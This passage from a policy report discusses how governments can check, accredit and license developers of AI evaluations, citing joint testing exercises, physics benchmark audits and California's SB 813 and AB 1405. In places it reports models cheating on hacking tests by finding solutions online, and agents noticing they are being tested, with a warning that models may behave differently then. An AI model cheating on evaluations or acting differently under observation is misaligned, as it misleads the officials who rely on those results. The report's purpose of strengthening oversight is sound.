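| EU code of practice | Final; voluntary | AI companies that sign it |

The Network's document still cited the first draft of AI 800-2 four months after the comment period closed. A public body that writes any of these drafts into a contract should name the version, because the text may change.

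The Network's guidance does not cover how to build a new evaluation, and it leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and uplift studies. A public body that commissions a test of a dangerous ability can therefore use the guidance's rules on claims, elicitation and logs, but it has to add requirements for the missing kinds of test. In an uplift study, for example, the developer should record who took part, how it decided which of them could use the AI, and what help the others had.

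### Pre-registration

A developer can produce a complete record and still mislead officials by choosing the method after seeing the results. It might run five versions of a test and report the most reassuring one, or decide that a score of 40% is "low" only once a model has scored 40%. Pre-registration makes this harder because researchers commit to their aims and methods before collecting data. The International Network considers pre-registration best practice for AI evaluations. In its version, evaluators write, review and approve the planned experiments, and even a draft report of results, before they start setting up the model.

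A developer could pre-register a test by submitting a dated plan to a public body that gives the claim, the tasks, the scoring rule, and the score that would count as worrying. After the test, officials would compare the final report with the plan and ask about any differences. The developer and the public body could keep the plan confidential, because publishing it might help an AI company prepare its model for the test.

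Elicitation is harder to plan because testers learn what works by trying things. They can still decide in advance how much time and computing power they will use, which questions they will use for tuning, and when they will stop. If they later find a better technique, they can use it and report it as a departure from the plan. Forbidding the change would be worse, since real attackers would not keep to the original plan.

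### Report templates and confidential versions

A standard template makes omissions easy to see and reports easier to compare. Bean and colleagues suggest that developers attach their checklist to a paper and explain every item they skipped. The same rule would suit official reports, since some items will not apply and developers should not have to invent answers.

There is little evidence on how well templates work. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a template that draws on business accounting, as part of a larger process for assessing AI systems. They tried the process on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but the trial was small and the process assesses AI systems, not evaluation developers.

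Evaluation software such as Inspect already logs results, so a public body could cut the time spent filling in forms by letting developers export details such as model versions and settings directly. The developer would then write only the parts that need judgement, such as the risk model and the limits. The template should also have a place for funding and employment ties.

Some of this information cannot be public. Questions may have to stay private to avoid contamination, and a log of successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals. Developers could write two versions of the report. The public body receives the full version, with the questions, elicitation methods and logs. The published version gives the claim, the number and type of tasks, the scores with their uncertainty, the access the developer had, and the limits. It also marks where the developer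 removed something and explains why.

Redaction can hide weak work as well as dangerous information. Officials who have read both the full and redacted versions could state publicly whether the missing material changes the conclusion. They should also settle disputes over what to remove, since an AI company might otherwise redact a result because it is embarrassing.

A promise of confidentiality needs a legal basis. When NIST asked for comments on AI 800-2, it said it did not plan to publish them but warned that emails and attachments might be subject to public disclosure. Developers will be reluctant to hand over sensitive logs on those terms. A public body that holds the logs also becomes a target for theft, so it may be safer for officials to read the most dangerous ones on the developer's premises.

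### Whether detailed rules would freeze the science

AI evaluation is a young field, and rules written now could lock in methods that soon become outdated. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report from a workshop that many existing practices do not suit AI agents, which act over long periods and pursue open-ended goals. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on a study of 14 models to describe a related problem, a gap between how reliable models look on benchmarks and how they perform in use. Rules that prescribed benchmark accuracy as the measure would have given developers little reason to look for that gap.

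Detailed rules can also encourage box-ticking. A commentator in Corporate Compliance Insights observes that organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. Narrow legal requirements may have the same effect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) says that New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law does not regulate evaluation developers, but a public body could make the same mistake in its rules for them.

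A rule can require developers to explain their method without telling them which method to use. For example, officials can ask how many attempts a model had at each task without prescribing a number. NIST's AI 200-2 draft takes a similar approach to design. It has organisations set out their objectives before they choose what to measure, and NIST argues that they need flexibility in how they measure AI because it has so many uses.

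This reply largely answers the worry about freezing the science, since a developer with a new method can use it and explain why. A few rules about method are still worth making mandatory. For example, testers should not tune their prompts on the questions used for the final score, because that would distort the result of almost any automated test. The reply is less convincing on box-ticking, because a developer can fill in every heading with standard phrases. Officials can prevent that only if they understand the subject well enough to question the answers and are willing to reject a report.

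Documentation also takes a larger share of a small developer's budget than of a large one's. The International Network leaves open which practices an evaluator with few resources should prioritise. A reasonable minimum would be the written claim, the record of elicitation and the full logs, because a developer can't reliably reconstruct them later. Someone else can analyse the errors or calculate the uncertainty from the logs afterwards.

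## Checking that an evaluation works

A thoroughly documented test can still be faulty. The grader might reject correct answers, some tasks might be impossible, or the model might find the solutions online. A public body that relies on outside developers needs ways to find these faults. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments support tools for verifying evaluations, partly because such tools could help officials decide which developers to accredit.

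Several methods for checking an evaluation are back-checks, in which someone else repeats part of an evaluator's work to see whether the result holds. Regulators also use back-checks outside AI, as in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. The table lists five ways to check a test, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The order can vary by test, since regrading advanced physics answers takes scarce experts, while rerunning a short test may take only an hour of computing.

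| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss | What officials need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade a random sample of answers | Grading mistakes, wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions | Leaked questions, weak elicitation | Questions, answers and grading rules; subject experts |
| Rerun the test | Bugs, undisclosed settings, lucky results | Faults in the tasks or the grader | The test's code; the same version of the model |
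| Add hidden tasks | Leaked questions, training to the test | Mistaken ideas that old and new tasks share | The model; experts to write tasks |
| Try models of known ability | Tests that are too easy, too hard or broken | Faults that affect only newer models | Several older or downloadable models |
| Replicate independently | Results that depend on one developer's choices | Assumptions that both teams share | A second team with the original developer's level of access |

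### Regrading a sample of answers

Officials start by drawing answers at random from the logs. Subject experts then grade them without seeing the original grades. This check doesn't require running the AI model again, so it works even after the company has withdrawn the model.

Suppose the experts regrade 60 answers and find no mistakes. If the grader made mistakes on 5% of answers, the chance of drawing 60 correctly graded ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Officials can therefore be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. When the experts find no mistakes in a sample of another size, dividing 3 by the number of answers approximates the upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence level. For 300 answers, that limit is about 1%.

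This calculation assumes that officials sampled at random from all the answers, that the experts graded correctly, and that mistakes occur independently. Mistakes are not independent if the sample includes several attempts at the same faulty question, so it is safer to draw each answer from a different question. The bound applies to passes and failures combined. If the model passed 30% of the tasks, only about 18 of the 60 answers would be passes. If the experts found no mistakes in those 18, officials could conclude only that fewer than about 15% of passes are wrong. An official who worries about a lenient grader should draw a separate sample of 60 passes.

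Regrading can greatly change a published score. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six benchmarks. On the three that draw on published exercises and similar problems, they examined 152 apparent failures and attributed only four to the model. The rest came from the grader or from faulty questions and reference answers. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, although the two expressions are equal.

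The same audit raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. But the audit also cut the number of questions from 202 to 116. The model answered about 96 questions correctly on average before the audit and about 91 after, so the higher percentage came from removing questions. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, is easier to interpret because the auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. The model's score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

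For four of the six benchmarks, the auditors looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so they were likely to find mistakes that had lowered its score and unlikely to find wrong answers that the grader had accepted. OpenAI sampled in a similar way when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which AI agents fix bugs in real software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any faulty tasks that o3 solved consistently. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were also broken.

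AI companies have good reason to look for mistakes that make their models seem less capable. But when a test measures a dangerous ability, a company has little reason to report that the grader missed some successes. A public body should therefore regrade both passes and failures, no matter who checked them earlier.

Officials who have to decide whether a score exceeds a safety threshold should worry about smaller grading mistakes than officials who only want to rank models. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, includes an audit of five models in which correcting the AI grader's mistakes moved no model by more than one place in the ranking. But *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests where methods turn questions into database queries, and there corrections changed which methods ranked highest.

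### Screening every task with AI

AI can examine far more tasks than experts have time to read. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to read each task's instructions, files and grading method. The tool flagged major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics and 42.2% in safety and alignment, where complicated grading caused many of the problems. Removing the flagged tasks changed some models' rankings.

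The tool also makes mistakes. It independently found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for AI agents, proposed to fix. Only 58% of its findings closely matched one of the maintainers' fixes, though some of the others were real faults that the maintainers had not included. The 25.7% figure is therefore a rough estimate. Officials could use such a tool to decide where experts should look first, but the experts should also read some tasks that it did not flag. If the tool runs on a model from the company under evaluation, it would be sensible to use a second tool from another company.

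### Rerunning the test and reading the logs

A rerun uses the same tasks, code and settings on the same version of the model, so any difference in the scores comes from the model's randomness or from how the test was run. This makes a rerun better than a fresh set of tasks at exposing a bug or an undisclosed setting.

Officials still have to allow for randomness in an agent's results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government institutes in which two AI agents each made ten attempts at each of 79 hacking puzzles. One agent solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other agent did so with 39. The uncertainty in their success rates shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Rerunning that test with one attempt per puzzle would have been a weak check, and ten attempts would have added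 little over five.

Officials who rerun an evaluation also have to make sure they are testing the same model as in the original run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save computing. A low score on a rerun could therefore result from a less capable copy of the model.

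A faulty test can give the same wrong result every time. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* traces errors that appear in both the code that generates reference answers and the code that replays the task, so rerunning the code cannot reveal them. Cheating can also inflate scores again if a test is rerun with the same internet access. NIST reports that CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a hacking task in the Cybench benchmark by finding a solution online, and one case involving o3. NIST also reports that models' performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked a website that hosts many benchmarks.

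Officials can find problems such as cheating by reading the logs, but they may need to read many if the problem is rare. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates in hacking tests from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. If 7.8% of runs involved cheating, a random sample of 60 logs would almost certainly include at least one case. If only 1% did, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, and officials would need roughly 300 logs for a 95% chance of seeing one. NIST also warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour, and it suggests using AI tools to scan the logs. People should check a sample of the tools' findings.

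### Hidden tasks and how many to write

If officials suspect that a model has seen an evaluation's questions or was trained on similar ones, they can add tasks that neither the developer nor the AI company has seen. Experts write the new tasks from the developer's description of the ability being tested and the kinds of task the test should include. Evaluators then test the model on the old and new tasks together. A much lower score on the new tasks suggests that the original score overstated the model's ability.

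With a small set of hidden tasks, officials can detect only a large gap between a model's score on those tasks and its score on the developer's tasks. Suppose a model passes 30% of a developer's 200 tasks. The standard error of that score is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. For 50 fresh hidden tasks at the same pass rate, it is about 6.5 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(3.2² + 6.5²), or about 7.2 points, so the scores must differ by about 14 points before officials can rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

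If the real gap were 14 points, chance would push the measured gap below the 14-point threshold about half the time, and the recheck would miss it. The real gap would have to be around 20 points for the recheck to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Writing 200 fresh tasks instead of 50 would lower the threshold to about 9 points. A set of 50 hidden tasks is therefore useful for catching a badly leaked test, but it cannot confirm a score to within a few points.

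These figures assume that both sets of tasks are random samples from the same larger pool, that the model attempts each task once, and that success on one task does not affect success on another. A model tends to pass or fail together tasks that share a template or a piece of software, so the real margins are wider. The two sets must also be equally hard. Officials can check this by giving both to people with relevant expertise, or to a model whose training ended before the developer wrote either set.

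Hidden tasks do not stay hidden for long if the company's computers record them. A public body can write new tasks for each important test, or run the model where the company cannot read the tasks. Both options add to the cost. Hidden tasks also do not show that a test measures the right thing, because officials who copy the developer's format copy any fault in it too.

### Models whose abilities are already known

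Officials can check an AI test by running it on models whose abilities they have established by other means. A weak model should do badly, a strong one should do well, and a model with extra training in the subject should do better than before. If the strong model fails almost everything, the software environment may be broken. If the weak one passes almost everything, the test is too easy to show much about newer models.

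The physics audit began with an informal check of this kind. Physicists reported that leading models were useful in their work, and AI had helped solve open problems in mathematics, yet the same models scored poorly on advanced physics benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues investigated the conflict and found that the benchmarks were largely at fault.

Officials can do most of this checking with downloadable models, without an AI company's permission. Establishing what a model can do is harder. Similar tests may share a fault, so agreement between them proves little. Observing people use the model on real tasks gives better evidence but takes longer. In some fields, extra training is a poor way to create a test model, because nobody should make a model better at designing weapons just to check a test. Training on a harmless subject with similar tasks would be safer, but the result would apply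 less directly to the dangerous one.

A test can also work well on known models and fail on a new one. A grader that handles short answers from older models may reject a newer model's longer ones, and tasks that were too hard may become too easy within months. Officials should repeat the check as models improve.

### Independent replication

In an independent replication, a second team designs its own way to examine the claim that the test is supposed to support. For example, the first team might measure laboratory troubleshooting with written questions, and the second might watch novices work through harmless experiments with the model's help. Agreement between these different methods would be good evidence that the result does not depend on one developer's choices. If they disagree, the written questions may not measure troubleshooting skill well.

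Ansari and colleagues partially replicated CritPt, a set of 70 advanced physics problems. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on the full set. Ansari and colleagues did not have the official solutions, so they derived their own for 56 of the problems. The model scored 82.6% on those before they repaired any of the questions. The 14 missing problems cannot explain the gap, because the model would have scored about 66% on the full set even if it had failed all of them.

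Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in how the two groups evaluated the answers, but they could not settle each disagreement because they could not compare their solutions with the official ones. Officials can avoid this problem by having developers include the reference answers in the confidential version of their report.

A full replication can cost as much as the original test and needs similar access to the model. It makes sense for tests that could stop a model's release and for new kinds of test that other developers are likely to copy. Where possible, officials should choose a second team from outside the first team's small group of specialists, since people with the same training may make the same assumptions.

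### Proficiency tests in laboratories

A proficiency test compares several evaluators by having them examine the same item, whereas the checks so far examine one evaluation. Laboratories that test food, water or blood take part in such tests regularly, and the international standard ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers.

Suppose an organiser sends 30 laboratories identical bottles of water containing 10.0 micrograms of lead per litre. Each laboratory measures the lead separately and reports its result. The organiser gives each laboratory a z-score, which is the reported value minus the true value, divided by a standard deviation the organiser has chosen. If that standard deviation is 0.5, a laboratory that reports 11.2 has a z-score of (11.2 − 10.0) ÷ 0.5, or 2.4. By convention, a score within 2 of zero is satisfactory, a score between 2 and 3 from zero is a warning, and a score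 3 or more from zero is a signal to act.

An organiser could send several AI evaluators the same model and test files, but that would only show how well they run a test, not how well they design one. To check design, the organiser could provide models of known ability and ask each developer to build its own test of that ability. This would be much more expensive than sending water samples to laboratories, and the organiser would need better evidence of the models' abilities than the developers' tests could provide.

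### The joint testing exercises

The closest AI has come to proficiency testing is a series of exercises by the International Network, which governments founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes tests that American, British and Singaporean institutes ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model, in October and November 2024.

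All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but the American institute reported a score of 96.4%, the British institute 94.8% and the Singaporean institute 89.9%. The institutes shared their code and logs and found two causes for the differences. Their software extracted the final answers differently, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

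The British and American institutes had reported error margins of about half a point, roughly a tenth of the difference that the technical choices caused. These margins account for chance but not for bugs. If a proficiency-test organiser had taken 96% as the true score and one point as the standard deviation, Singapore's first result would have had a z-score of about −6. This is only an illustration, since the network set neither value. The institutes also worked together on the results, whereas laboratories in a proficiency test report separately.

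The institutes also ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer. The American institute scored 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The gap arose because the American team chose to spend more time improving its instructions and to have the model reason step by step, while the others gave basic instructions.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested two downloadable models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI grader with human graders. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave a warning and then provided harmful information anyway, and the AI grader accepted the response because of the warning. Repeated runs in English and Japanese gave consistent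 results, so rerunning the test would not have revealed the problem that the human graders found.

A third exercise tested AI agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Seah and colleagues gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two AI graders disagreed with human graders on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were usually more lenient, except in Mandarin Chinese. The human graders sometimes disagreed with each other too, partly because some tasks were ambiguous. For example, graders had to decide whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

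Each agent attempted each task only once. The better agent passed about 46% of tasks on average. With 156 tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so small differences between languages may be due to chance. Translation errors in the simulated tools added uncertainty.

UK AISI led the hacking part of an international joint testing exercise. According to its summary, *International joint testing exercise*, the agents met faults in the computing environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. They could still have completed these tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores, and anyone who saw only the success rates would have attributed the failures to the agents.

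The summary and the full report also differ on which agent's performance fell when testers increased the randomness of its output. The summary names Model F, while Seah and colleagues name Model E in the full report. Officials can find this kind of mistake with very little effort by comparing a summary with the full results.

All three exercises relied mainly on public benchmarks, although Kenya wrote some new tasks for the third. They provide good evidence that skilled public institutes can get different results from the same test, but less evidence about how well outside developers design tests, because the institutes did not ask several developers to build tests of the same ability. The AI Security Institute announced in July 2026 that the network plans further guidance on testing agents.

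### When a recheck disagrees with the original

Checks of an evaluation can also be wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes faults in its own checks of benchmarks. In one kind, researchers edited the questions to see whether the answers would change, but the scoring code did not use the edited text, so the edits appeared to make no difference when they had not been tested. In another, changing the format made answers harder for the software to read, and the researchers counted this as a change in the model's behaviour.

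Officials should therefore investigate a disagreement before they blame the developer. The institutes' first exercise offers a good procedure, in which both sides exchange code and logs, trace the difference to particular answers, and run the test again after fixing the cause. Deciding in advance how large a gap will trigger this work also helps, because officials may otherwise investigate only the results they dislike.

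### Results that are reproducible but misleading

Most of these checks take place under test conditions, and a model may behave differently when something suggests it is being tested. If it does, the results of a rerun, a set of hidden tasks and an independent replication could all match the original result and still be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Agents in the third exercise sometimes remarked that their environment was simulated. In English, Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for one agent and five for the other. The International Network asks evaluators to report these remarks and discuss how they might affect the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so logs without such remarks do not show that the model failed to recognise the test.

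Reassuring results are harder to check. If a model completes a dangerous task during a test, officials know it can do so, but if it refuses or fails, they know less about what it would do elsewhere. They can compare the test with evidence from ordinary use, such as incident reports and records of how the model handled similar requests, though there may be little of this for an unreleased model.

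## Registering, accrediting or licensing evaluation developers

A public body cannot recheck every test it receives. It can save effort by also judging the organisations that design and run tests, then checking the least proven organisations most closely. It can list developers (registration), recognise competent ones (accreditation) or allow only approved ones to do the work (licensing).

Mistakes do more harm when the status is stricter. Registering a weak developer does little harm as long as nobody takes it as an endorsement. Accrediting one could lead officials to act on a bad test. Refusing a licence to a good developer stops its evaluation work altogether. A public body therefore needs a more reliable way to tell good developers from weak ones for licensing than for registration.

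### Approving an organisation, a method or a person

An approved organisation has suitable staff and procedures, but its next test may still be poor. OpenAI helped produce SWE-bench Verified and later found many faulty tasks in it.

A public body can instead approve a method, such as a particular test with its scoring rules, no matter who uses it. But even a capable evaluator can apply a sound method incorrectly, as Singapore's institute did at first in the joint mathematics test.

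Approvals of methods and approvals of organisations also go out of date for different reasons. A method can become useless within months if its questions leak or if every new model passes. An organisation's skills usually last longer, but a small nonprofit could lose the expertise that earned its approval if two people resigned.

The third option is to approve individuals, as governments do with doctors and accountants. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes "professionalising" a field as giving it the qualities of a profession, usually training or certification, and sometimes codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices. Approving individuals suits audits, where one person can lead the work and sign the report, better than test design, where a test of biological risk may need a virologist, a statistician and a programmer working together.

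Laboratory accreditation covers both an organisation and its methods. A laboratory's certificate comes with a list of the tests it has shown it can perform competently, and evaluation developers could hold the same kind of certificate.

### The steps of accreditation

Most industrial countries have a national accreditation body, such as the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS). These bodies assess applicants under an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Its procedure would also work for developers of AI evaluations, although it was not written for AI. For example, a small firm could apply for accreditation to design tests of whether AI models help people fix failed virology experiments.

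1. **Application.** The firm describes its legal status, staff, funding and past evaluations. The accreditation body then has to check that it can find assessors who understand the subject. For AI this could be the hardest step, since the people who know enough may work for the applicant's rivals or for AI companies.
2. **Scope.** The two sides agree on exactly what the accreditation would cover. "AI safety testing" would be far too broad. "Written tests of troubleshooting in virology" would let an official see at once that the firm has no recognised skill in testing for hacking.
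3. **Review of methods.** Assessors read the firm's procedures and the full records of some earlier tests. They compare these with the documentation requirements set out earlier.
4. **Witnessed work.** Assessors watch the staff do the job. In a laboratory they would stand beside a technician. Here they might watch the firm turn a risk into a set of pilot questions, try them on a downloadable model, and decide which ones to discard.
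5. **Decision.** People who did not take part in the assessment decide whether to accredit the firm. This protects the decision from assessors who have grown friendly with the applicant, or who have fallen out with it.
6. **Monitoring and renewal.** Under ISO/IEC 17011, accreditation runs in cycles of at most five years, normally with no more than two years between visits.

Having assessors watch applicants work is the step most worth keeping for AI, because reviewing documents alone favours applicants who write well. It is also the step that takes the most time. Assessors need to see the applicant design a test, because watching staff run a finished one would show only that they can conduct evaluations.

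The usual intervals between reassessments are too long because AI changes quickly. ChatGPT, for example, did not exist five years before December 2026. A public body could keep the usual procedure but reassess developers every year, or whenever a developer loses key staff or a recheck finds a serious fault in its work.

ISO/IEC 17011 already allows for methods that change quickly. An accreditation body can grant a "flexible scope", which lets an organisation alter its methods, or add similar ones, within the competence assessors have confirmed. The virology firm could write new troubleshooting tasks without applying again, but it would need a fresh assessment before it offered studies with human participants. Assessors have to check more closely how the firm validates new methods, since they will not see each one before the firm uses it.

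### What the ISO standards establish

Several standards with similar numbers apply to different organisations, and a certificate under one of them is easily mistaken for evidence of something else.

| Standard | Who follows it | Relevance to evaluation developers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | How to assess and monitor an applicant |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | The closest fit: valid methods, uncertainty, comparison with other laboratories |
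| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that make or use AI | How an organisation manages its AI, with little on whether a particular test works |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Firms that certify management systems of any kind | General rules for those firms' auditors |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Firms that certify AI management systems | Further rules for auditors who check companies against ISO/IEC 42001 |

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to run itself. An auditor who certifies a company's management system against ISO/IEC 42001 checks, for example, that someone is responsible for assessing risks and that the company acts on the findings. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is meant to ensure that these auditors understand AI, but an auditor could meet that standard without having designed a test for dangerous AI abilities.

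Accreditation work in Britain has so far concentrated on firms that certify AI management systems, for which UKAS has been developing accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1. This will help customers choose a certifier, but officials will still need another way to decide who should build an AI evaluation for biological weapons risks.

ISO/IEC 17025 comes much closer, because it requires a laboratory that devises its own method to validate it by showing that it suits its intended use. The laboratory must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and, where it can, compare its results with those of other laboratories. A developer that met these requirements would already have done much of what a public body would otherwise check.

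This kind of accreditation faces the same difficulty as proficiency tests, because AI evaluators have few examples with known properties to check themselves against. Assessors could confirm that a developer reasons carefully about validity, but they would struggle to confirm that its test of whether a model helps with weapons gives the right answer. Accreditation would be most credible for narrow tests whose answers experts can check, and least credible for tests of whether a model would deceive its users.

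Accountants have standards for checking things other than financial accounts. ICAEW, a British accountants' body, argues in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that one of these, ISAE 3000, can apply to AI assurance, though it acknowledges a debate about whether that is enough. ISAE 3000 covers how a practitioner gathers evidence and reports a conclusion, but not how to judge whether a set of virology questions measures skill in virology.

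### SB 813: a voluntary mark of expertise

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates the status of independent verification organisation (IVO), and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors.

Many descriptions of SB 813 are out of date. The bill as of July would have set up a seven-member standards commission to publish two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance with the law and one for systems that went well beyond it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The legislature later removed the commission and the tiers. The bill-tracking site GovBuddy still mentions the commission in its summary, although the enacted text on the same page does not.

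Under the enacted text, as GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces it, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop application requirements and criteria for IVOs, and procedures for suspending them. An applicant has to submit:

- its qualifications
- information showing that it meets the agency's criteria
- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use
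- any documents the agency needs to check the application.

The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify suitable metrics and methods, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also look at existing standards when it writes the criteria, and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

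By the definitions used here, this is closer to accreditation than to registration, because the agency judges expertise. The application also covers methods, which a simple check of staff and finances would not. But the law omits several usual steps. It does not require the agency to watch applicants work or to set them a trial. Designations do not expire, and the agency has no deadline for designating its first IVO. The agency could use its own criteria to require that applicants be observed at work and that designations be renewed, and it has more than a year to decide whether to do so.

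Under the law, the agency may also learn of changes in method late. An IVO reports once a year on its standards and methods and on any changes to what it said in its application, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If it replaced its main benchmark a month after designation, the agency might not learn of it for eleven months or more. A shorter deadline for reporting important changes would add very little to an IVO's burden.

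It is unclear whether people who only design tests can register as IVOs under SB 813. The law defines an IVO as a type of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts a "covered" audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. On that reading, a university group that writes hacking tests but audits nobody could not become an IVO. Yet the law also lets an IVO register with the agency without conducting audits of compliance with state law. The agency should settle this in its criteria, since some of the most skilled developers have never done a compliance audit.

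The law can still affect a test designer indirectly. If an IVO lists the university's hacking test among its proposed methods, the agency may want evidence that the test works. The IVO will have to get that evidence from the university, although the university itself has no obligations to the state.

The law explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit before developing or deploying an AI system. An AI company might still choose an IVO for its reputation, and an audit that follows standards identified under the law can count as evidence in court. Whether these incentives attract applicants will depend largely on what customers and insurers ask for.

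### AB 1405: a registry that excludes outsiders

AB 1405 affects the market more than SB 813 does but requires less proof of skill. The text published in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering.

To register, an auditor gives its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It also supplies a standard operating procedure, which must cite any standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. The auditor may redact trade secrets. It pays an annual fee no higher than the reasonable cost of running the scheme, and has 90 days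 to report a change that makes its public entry materially wrong.

The law does not require auditors to pass an examination or other test of competence before they register. Once registered, an auditor must staff each audit with people who together have the necessary knowledge and skills, and must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. The auditor therefore judges its own competence first, and the agency may investigate later if someone complains.

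AB 1405 is thus a registration scheme with one feature of licensing, which is that it excludes people who do not register. It doesn't select among those who do. The registry must prominently state that California does not endorse the auditors on it, but customers may miss this, particularly since auditors must display their registration number in all their advertising.

Most evaluation developers fall outside the law. Suppose a firm audits an AI company for the safety controls that state law requires, and uses a university's hacking test in the audit. The firm has to register but the university does not, even if the whole audit depends on the test. The most useful provision here requires a firm that claims its methods are valid to publish an explanation of why, and the university's reputation alone would be a weak explanation.

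Licensed accountants and accounting firms can instead meet the law's rules on reports and independence by following their own profession's standards, which also cover competence. This means they don't have to satisfy two sets of rules, and California already disciplines accountants through a state board. However, accountants are trained in evidence and internal controls, and a licence to practise does not show that they can test AI models.

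The two laws overlap. An organisation designated as an IVO in 2028 would still have to register from 2029 to conduct covered audits, because SB 813 gives it no exemption. It is uncertain how much work there will be for IVOs or registered auditors. According to the committee's July analysis, California had yet to enact any requirement for an independent AI audit. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards such requirements.

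### Licensing proposals in the United States

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It also uses the term "independent verification organisation", but with much greater legal weight than in California. As the California committee describes it, CAISI would license these organisations, set their qualifications and discipline them. The largest AI developers would have to retain a licensed one twice a year.

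The licence covers people who audit companies' compliance and judge their safety measures, so it would apply to test designers only if they also did that work. The proposal would make CAISI responsible for licensing. Because CAISI runs its own evaluations, its staff would know what good work looks like, but they would also be licensing organisations whose results might contradict their own. CAISI's small budget would have to grow considerably, because assessing an applicant properly requires the same scarce experts as testing a model.

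Virginia has taken a more cautious approach with HB 797, which provides for a study of licensing before the state decides whether to require it. The study could show how many organisations would qualify for a licence before any rule bars the rest from working, but it would not improve evaluations in the meantime.

Anthropic also proposed in June that government explore licensing evaluators, as part of a framework that would require independent evaluation. An AI company's support does not prove that licensing is a good idea, since a company might prefer a small group of licensed evaluators it already knows.

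### The EU's plan to score evaluators

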